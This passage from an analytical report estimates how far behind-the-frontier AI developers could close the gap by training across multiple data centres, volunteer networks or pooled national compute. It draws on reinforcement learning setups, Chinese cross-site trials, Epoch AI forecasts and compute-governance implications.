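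Ruan and colleagues did make such a comparison, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and machines in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Their system came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. Sending only the changes to the model was essential, because sending the full 8-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps link would have taken 128 seconds, longer than the 45 seconds of generation. Sixteen chips from two cloud providers cost $26 to $27 per hour with no long commitment, compared with $32 to $38 for a tightly linked cluster that they had to reserve for at least a day or a week.

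Other developers keep the generators close to the trainer. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of chips for training and generation that share a fast network. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes teaching a model to use a computer, with the simulated desktops on remote machines and the model in one cluster. A developer with enough chips in one place avoids having to manage several regions. But a developer can't add generators to the trainer's cluster once that cluster has no free machines, according to a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

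### How much of the work could be spread out

How much this helps a follower depends on how developers divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose generators do four fifths of the computation in reinforcement learning. Scattered sites could then do 40% of the total computation if reinforcement learning takes half of it, and 64% if reinforcement learning takes 80%.

Little public evidence shows how developers actually divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects much of a future 10-gigawatt cluster's computation to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but this is a forecast and gives no number. The runs described above do not help much either, because their developers started from models that others had pretrained.

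Generating synthetic data, which a model writes for later training, is even easier to spread across sites than reinforcement learning. The model doesn't change while it writes, so each site needs to receive it only once, and no text becomes stale. Sending the 800-gigabit model would take less than four hours, even at the upload speed of a typical home connection. In a project called SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect split a model's layers among pooled machines in scattered locations and generated four million worked solutions. It then used some of this data to train INTELLECT-3 in one place.

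### What still needs a strong site

At a ratio of 4 to 1, a run with 500,000 chips would still need 100,000 for the trainer. Fireworks AI agrees that the trainer needs dense, tightly connected hardware. Reinforcement learning therefore lets a follower use a smaller strong site, perhaps a fifth of the size, but the follower still needs one.

A follower might be able to split the trainer as well. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a version of DiLoCo for reinforcement learning in which several trainers merged after every eight steps and sent only the changes large enough to affect the model's next calculation. It matched ordinary DiLoCo on four small models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they estimate that keeping trainers busy 90% of the time would require links of 2.6 Gbps, compared with 44 Gbps for ordinary DiLoCo. The result is promising, but these models are far below frontier scale.

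The harder requirement is a strong base model. Jaghouar and colleagues expected that larger gains would require a better one. A follower that has to pretrain its own faces all the problems of training across sites before its generators become useful. It can avoid this by starting from an open model, as Cursor did, but then its progress depends on what other developers choose to release.

Long tasks with tools add a different kind of coordination. A model learning to program needs a separate virtual machine for each attempt, where it can edit files and run code. Each of Cursor's clusters managed hundreds of thousands of these machines and could start more than 500 per second. Restarting a long attempt means repeating a lot of work, so the company also saved snapshots of the machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes spreading such environments over several clusters.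 The environments mostly need ordinary processors, which makes them easier to place at other sites, but running them reliably takes a lot of engineering.

Long tasks also make staleness worse. If the trainer produces an update every 25 minutes, a three-hour attempt spans seven updates, just within INTELLECT-3's limit of eight versions. The developer could update the model less often, but learning would be slower. These delays also arise at a single site, so they weaken the case for relying on reinforcement learning more than they weaken the case for spreading it across sites.

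Mixture-of-experts models can increase the return traffic. Small numerical differences may lead the trainer to send a token to different experts than the generator did, which disturbs learning. Cursor therefore had its generators send back the experts used for each token in every mixture-of-experts layer. With 60 such layers and 8 experts per token, that is 480 numbers, or about a kilobyte, per token. This is over a hundred times as much data as the token and its probability. For the largest possible INTELLECT-3 step, the total would be about 2 terabits, or an average of 1.4 Gbps for all generators combined. Data centres could handle that, but many home connections would have difficulty carrying their share.

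### What would settle the question

Two kinds of evidence are missing. The first is a leading laboratory's breakdown of the computation used to make one recent model, with separate figures for pretraining, producing synthetic data, generating attempts during reinforcement learning, and learning from those attempts. This would show how much of a frontier model's training a laboratory behind the leaders could move away from its best site.

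The second is a direct comparison on a model with at least 100 billion parameters, learning programming tasks that take hours. A developer would start three runs from the same base model with the same amount of computation. One would stay at a single site, another would place its generators in several distant regions, and the third would also split the trainer between two sites. The developer would need to compare the finished models as well as the speed of the runs, because most published tests across regions measure only how fast data moves.

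## Whether followers could gather enough chips, power and cooperation

Reinforcement learning and rare merging both give a follower more freedom over where it puts its chips, but neither reduces the number it needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that methods needing less communication change how developers can use chips, but that whoever has the most chips still benefits. A follower that has enough chips in the wrong places can solve that problem by joining sites, but doing so doesn't make up for having too few chips.

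### How many chips a run needs

Grok 4 is a convenient target because Epoch AI has estimated its training computation at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and at 30% utilisation about 6 × 10¹⁴ of them go into training. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so:

chips = 5 × 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 100,000

Given the penalty discussed earlier, eight sites that rarely merge might need 1.5 times as many chips. The table also shows a slower run of 180 days and a run five times larger.

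| Run | H100-equivalents at one site | With a penalty of 1.5 | At each of eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 100,000 | 150,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days | 54,000 | 81,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days | 490,000 | 730,000 | 91,000 |

Leading laboratories haven't disclosed the size of their 2026 frontier runs, which are probably larger than Grok 4's. The last row assumes one more year of growth at the recent rate of fivefold per year. The largest site in May 2026 could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about 13 days. A follower whose chips can't work with 8-bit numbers would need about twice as many chips as the table shows.

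Power is a smaller problem at this scale. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design could do 100 times as much training as Grok 4 required, also in 100 days. At that ratio, a run the size of Grok 4 takes about 100 MW, or 150 MW with the penalty. That is about 19 MW at each of eight sites, so a follower with efficient chips could probably find the power, perhaps even at one site, though older chips would draw more. The run five times larger would take about 750 MW with the penalty, so a follower with a weak grid would have a much better reason to divide it.

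Money is harder to find. The data centres and racks in Epoch AI's design cost about $240 billion, so a hundredth of that capacity would cost about $2.4 billion, and the penalty adds another $1.2 billion for extra chips. Digging a 3,000 km fibre route would cost much less, about $160 million at Epoch AI's rate.

### A cloud company with several sites

A cloud company that owns several sites has the easiest task, because a single management controls all the chips. But the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together.

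Most cloud chips also have customers already. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which over 98% of language-model jobs used fewer than 100 chips. A cloud company can serve jobs that small from many mid-sized clusters, but it would have to turn some of those customers away during a frontier run. If the run took 150,000 chips for 100 days, the company would give up about $600 million in rent, at about $1.65 per chip per hour. That rate is close to what Ruan and colleagues paid for chips without a long commitment. The company would lose less if many of its chips were idle, and more if they were better than the ones Ruan and colleagues rented.

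If Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the computing power of a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents, three sites like it would have about 160,000. That would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, even with the penalty, if Huawei could use the chips for nothing else. The run five times larger would take the same three sites about 15 months.

Telecom companies that also run data centres can probably get fibre most easily. China Telecom has tested synchronous training over its own network at least twice. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test, in which engineers from China Telecom and Huawei joined 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 km apart and measured a loss of 3%. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing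 Cluster* appears to describe the same trial, which used a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters and reached over 95% of single-site performance.

The second test used a longer route of 500 km over installed fibre. According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, China Telecom trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs and measured 97 to 99% of single-site performance. The fibre ran in a loop between Tianjin and Beijing, which are much less than 500 km apart. China Telecom calls this a pilot commercial deployment but names no customer or finished model.

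With so few chips, the test put little demand on the network. The gradient of a model this size is 2.8 terabits at 16 bits per entry, which the test's 3.2 Tbps link could carry in 0.9 seconds. If the chips were H100s at 30% utilisation, also using 16-bit numbers, a batch of 4 million tokens would take them about 14 seconds, so waiting for the whole exchange would make each step only 6% longer. With 100 times as many chips and the same batch, computing would take 0.14 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time. A frontier run would use larger batches, but the earlier estimate for two sites at roughly the scale of Grok 4 was still 185 Tbps, almost 60 times what China Telecom's link carried.

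### A 100-billion-parameter model on nine clusters

Li, Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. At its peak, the run used 10,112 chips across nine clusters. Ordinary lines of 10 to 25 Gbps were enough to connect them because the clusters merged their work only rarely.

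The method is a version of DiLoCo with a central merging service. The service ran on 16 ordinary servers without AI chips. About every two hours, each cluster sent in its parameters, roughly 400 gigabytes, and received the merged version. The slowest clusters spent 195 seconds sending, 110 waiting for the merge and 135 receiving. The total of 440 seconds in two hours matches the 6% overhead the team reports.

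Clusters of different speeds don't have to wait for each other in this system, which can make training unstable. The service therefore compares the size of each cluster's update with the sizes of recent ones and leaves out any that is abnormally large. In the team's tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, asynchronous DiLoCo failed to converge without this check and trained steadily with it. The team warns that updates from a cluster over 100 times slower than the others would still arrive too late to be useful.

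The 6% measures time, not how much the model learned. The finished model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B on all seven benchmarks the team reports, and lower than Qwen2.5-72B on five of them. These models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't show whether merging rarely hurt performance. A more controlled test used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 16 small clusters. The new method scored higher than data parallelism on a reasoning benchmark (72.6 against 69.4) but lower on general knowledge (76.1 against 77.1) and reading comprehension (68.2 against 70.3).

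The run also shows how borrowed capacity can change and fail. The set of available clusters changed six times for planned reasons. One newly built cluster had 31 of the 41 cluster failures, while the other eight had ten in total. Training continued elsewhere each time. A follower that assembles a network from whatever clusters it can get should expect its newest sites to be the least reliable.

This was a serious training run, but still far from the frontier. By the usual formula, it took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 360 times less than Grok 4. The 10,112 chips had a combined theoretical computing power equal to about 3,300 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, they would take 16 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The team made the software work across nine clusters, but a frontier run would need about 59 times as much hardware to finish in 100 days.

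### A country whose chips have many owners

A country may have that much hardware without any one organisation controlling it. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper led by China's Purple Mountain Laboratories, describes the country's high-end AI chips as few, mixed and scattered. Export controls make Nvidia's best chips scarce, and competing sales channels divide up the ones that arrive. Chinese manufacturers make many incompatible designs. Local governments have built AI data centres as public infrastructure, which spreads the chips across many cities.

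China also has a national plan, "East Data, West Compute", to connect its data centres in one computing network. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) says the plan calls for eight regional hubs and ten large clusters of data centres. Such a network could help the government find spare capacity, but connecting the centres doesn't give anyone the right to use all their chips for one model.

Some of those chips may be available. Zhou and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that many Chinese companies had stopped training general models after DeepSeek released its own for free, which left a lot of computing power unused. They proposed that businesses use it for small jobs, adapting existing models on a few dozen chips for a few days. Demand for such jobs could grow quickly, so the chips that were idle in 2025 may be in use now.

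Using chips from several owners in one run is difficult even if all the owners agree, because each centre has its own queue of jobs. Suppose two jobs both need chips at centres A and B. If the first gets its chips at A and the second gets its chips at B, neither can start, because each holds chips the other needs. Zhou and colleagues propose a coordinator that keeps one common order for all jobs, with software at each centre that rearranges the local queue to match. An important job could push out others only when every centre it needs is ready. If one centre took its chips back, the others would release theirs too.

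Pooling chips from several owners requires each one to let an outsider reorder its queue and interrupt its customers. The owners also rank their customers differently, use internal network addresses that can clash, and need a way to divide the bill. Software can handle the addresses and translate the rankings, but a city government would still need a reason to give up its chips for three months to train someone else's model. A national run would therefore need either a lot of money or an order from the central government.

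According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier Chinese trials had linked different sites and different kinds of chips, but never sites with different owners. They expect developers of general models to choose one owner and one city where possible, use at most three centres, and prefer moving servers into nearby buildings to training over long distances.

Their own test trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, split into clusters representing different owners. More than 2,000 km of fibre connected the clusters, which used pipeline parallelism. The table shows how much the network's condition affected efficiency, measured relative to one cluster with the same batch size.

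| Arrangement | Time per step | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two clusters | 68.4 s | 89% |
| Two clusters, sending data during computation | 64.4 s | 94% |
| Two clusters, with other traffic on the link | 171.1 s | 35% |
| The same, with reserved capacity | 70.2 s | 86% |
| Two clusters, link limited to 400 Mbps | 185.3 s | 33% |

Efficiency reached 98% with batches about four times as large. Distance alone slowed training only a little, but congestion and a slow link each made it almost three times slower. A national run would therefore need reserved network capacity between all its centres, as well as permission to use their chips.

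China has an optical network joining 40 cities, but the sources cited here do not show that it has been used for a frontier training run. Gizmodo's *China launches 34,175-mile AI network that acts like one massive supercomputer* (2025) describes the network as 55,000 km long, and the project's director, Liu Yunjie, claims it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. That equals the best result in the 24-chip test, which may be where the number comes from. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the network as a facility for testing new network designs. Its best-known demonstration, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km*, moved 72 terabytes of data over 1,000 km.

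Other Chinese results are also hard to translate into the cost of a real run. Zhou and colleagues mention that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom ran a trial over 1,500 km with mixed chips, but complain that groups like these publish few details. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with Huawei chips in several data centres in which a better pipeline schedule cut the chips' idle time by up to 79%. The comparison is with an earlier schedule, so it doesn't show how close the system came to the performance of a single site.

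The main Chinese results compare as follows. The developers made all the measurements themselves.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Connection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 100 billion | up to 10,112 | nine clusters, 10 to 25 Gbps | 6% overhead |
| Lei and colleagues | apparently 175 billion | 1,024 | 120 km | 3% loss |
| China Telecom's second test | 177 billion | 1,024 | 500 km of fibre in a loop, 3.2 Tbps | 97 to 99% of one site |
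| Zhou and colleagues | 101 billion | 24 | over 2,000 km | 89 to 98% on a clear link |

None of these runs is at frontier scale, and a country trying to reach it could need more clusters than the method can handle. A Grok 4-sized run in 100 days would take about 530 clusters like the nine that Li, Chen and colleagues used, even with no penalty for infrequent merging. Their merging servers had plenty of spare capacity with nine clusters, but the team expects the central design to have trouble with hundreds. The model would also learn less efficiently, since small models already lose a lot of efficiency with 64 replicas. A government able to requisition chips from 530 clusters would do better to move them to a few big sites.

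### A volunteer network

Enough chips exist for a volunteer run, but nobody can order their owners to take part. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in December 2025, so a Grok 4-sized run with a penalty of 1.5 would need only about 1% of them. Many may be idle for long periods, but their owners are mostly companies with other plans for them.

Private fibre doesn't suit thousands of small owners. Connecting them with dedicated cables would cost far more than connecting a few sites, and it would give up the main advantage of using the internet, that anyone can join. They would have to compress what they send, merge their work only rarely, and accept the resulting penalty.

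With 10,000 participants, Epoch AI's rough formula gives a penalty of 6. A run as good as Grok 4's would then need about 600,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 60 from each participant. That is more than seven servers with eight H100s each, which only a data centre would have. Relying on home users instead would require far more participants, and the penalty would probably grow.

The companies behind these networks can't afford to supply the chips themselves. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. That is about 6% of the $2.4 billion needed to build enough capacity for Grok 4 at one site.

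### Epoch AI's forecast for internet training

Epoch AI nevertheless found very fast growth. The largest internet runs grew about 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, which it puts at 20 times per year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold per year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close after:

log(1,000) / log(20/5) ≈ 5.0 years

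Epoch AI says the gap would take five and a half years to close. That is only slightly longer than five years, but the difference matters for the claim that training runs over the internet won't catch up this decade, because five years from December 2025 is the end of 2030. The growth rate is also uncertain. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years would be only about 14 times per year, and at that rate the gap would take 6.6 years to close.

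Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, and uses two earlier networks to estimate how large a training run over the internet could become. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, it would have needed six and a half years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

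Even this comparison is generous because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, protein simulations and AI training are such different workloads that raw speed doesn't carry over directly. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors, but Epoch AI calculates that it would train a model only as fast as about 4,100 H100s at 30% utilisation. Home graphics cards have become much faster since then, but data centre chips have improved too.

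The second comparison is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money by running specialised computers. Epoch AI estimated the cost of building the network at about $30 billion by multiplying its computing rate by one mining company's building costs per unit of computing. The same money would buy about a gigawatt of AI chips and data centres, enough for a training run of around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as large as Grok 4's.

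Bitcoin mining computers can't train language models, but Bitcoin shows that payments can attract a huge amount of hardware without one company owning it all. It would probably be harder to attract the same investment to a training network, because contributors have to exchange large updates with each other, can't easily prove that their work was useful, and may be paid only if the finished model earns money. Bitcoin miners can work alone, and anyone can check their results with very little computing.

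From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The lower figure doesn't fit its estimate that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, has a useful speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times that. The estimate may be too high, though. If the peers accepted in an average round of Covenant-72B had only the minimum hardware, they would supply about a fifth of the estimated speed, and folding@home's peak would be about 14 times theirs.

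Epoch AI expects that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, and says this allows three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But these runs grow 20-fold per year, so a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase would take 2.8. Three to six years is about right for fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap to the frontier is closing.

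Correcting this strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. Even in the Bitcoin case, internet runs would reach their limit after 2.8 years and still be some 16 times smaller than the frontier, which would be at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew fivefold per year. In the folding@home case, they would reach their limit sooner and be about 200 times smaller.

Recent runs suggest that growth in the computation used for training over the internet has already slowed. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did in late 2024. That is about fivefold growth per year, the same as at the frontier, so the gap wouldn't close at that rate. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and one well-funded project could change it, but catching up this decade still looks unlikely. Epoch AI does expect better training methods and hardware to keep internet-trained models from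 falling too far behind in capability.

### If the leading US laboratories slowed down

All these forecasts assume that leaders keep increasing the size of their runs. Suppose they stopped at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the compute used to train Grok 4. The run by Li, Chen and colleagues was about 1,800 times smaller, so developers who used their method and increased their own runs fivefold each year would need 4.7 years to catch up. Followers with large single sites may already be much closer.

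A slowdown would also let followers train for longer on fewer chips. Developers seldom train for more than six months, but they could take longer if the leaders weren't moving ahead. Over 300 days, a Grok 4-sized run with a penalty of 1.5 needs about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the number for 100 days. Horinger alone is estimated to have roughly 50,000. The larger run would need about 240,000, which a follower might have across several sites but not at one.

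A pause would make the limit on internet projects' growth less important. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could do a run slightly larger than 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would probably lose most of that computation to the inefficiency of having many participants. A cloud company with three or four big sites would probably catch up long before an internet project did.

How quickly followers could catch up would also depend on who gets new chips. If the leaders bought fewer, more would be available to others, unless export controls blocked sales abroad. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to remain relevant because training across sites doesn't make chips less important. They also note that the biggest cloud companies can quickly adopt any useful method that smaller projects invent. During a slowdown, those companies might choose not to use such methods for larger runs, which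 would leave followers with more of the benefit.

### Rules that count large sites

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governments knowing where the largest data centres are. Joining sites makes the size of any one data centre a less reliable sign of what its owner can train, but the owner still needs a very large number of chips. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could track the few companies with enough chips, because their chip purchases and construction projects are hard to hide. Rules based on an owner's total computing power, or on the computation used in a run, would therefore suit multi-site training better than rules based on the size of one site. Epoch AI notes that rules covering only training in large data centres could miss models small enough to be trained over the internet. For now, that means models trained with up to around a thousandth of the computation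 used for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning could further weaken the link between large sites and capable models, since much of the work doesn't need a large site or a fast private network.
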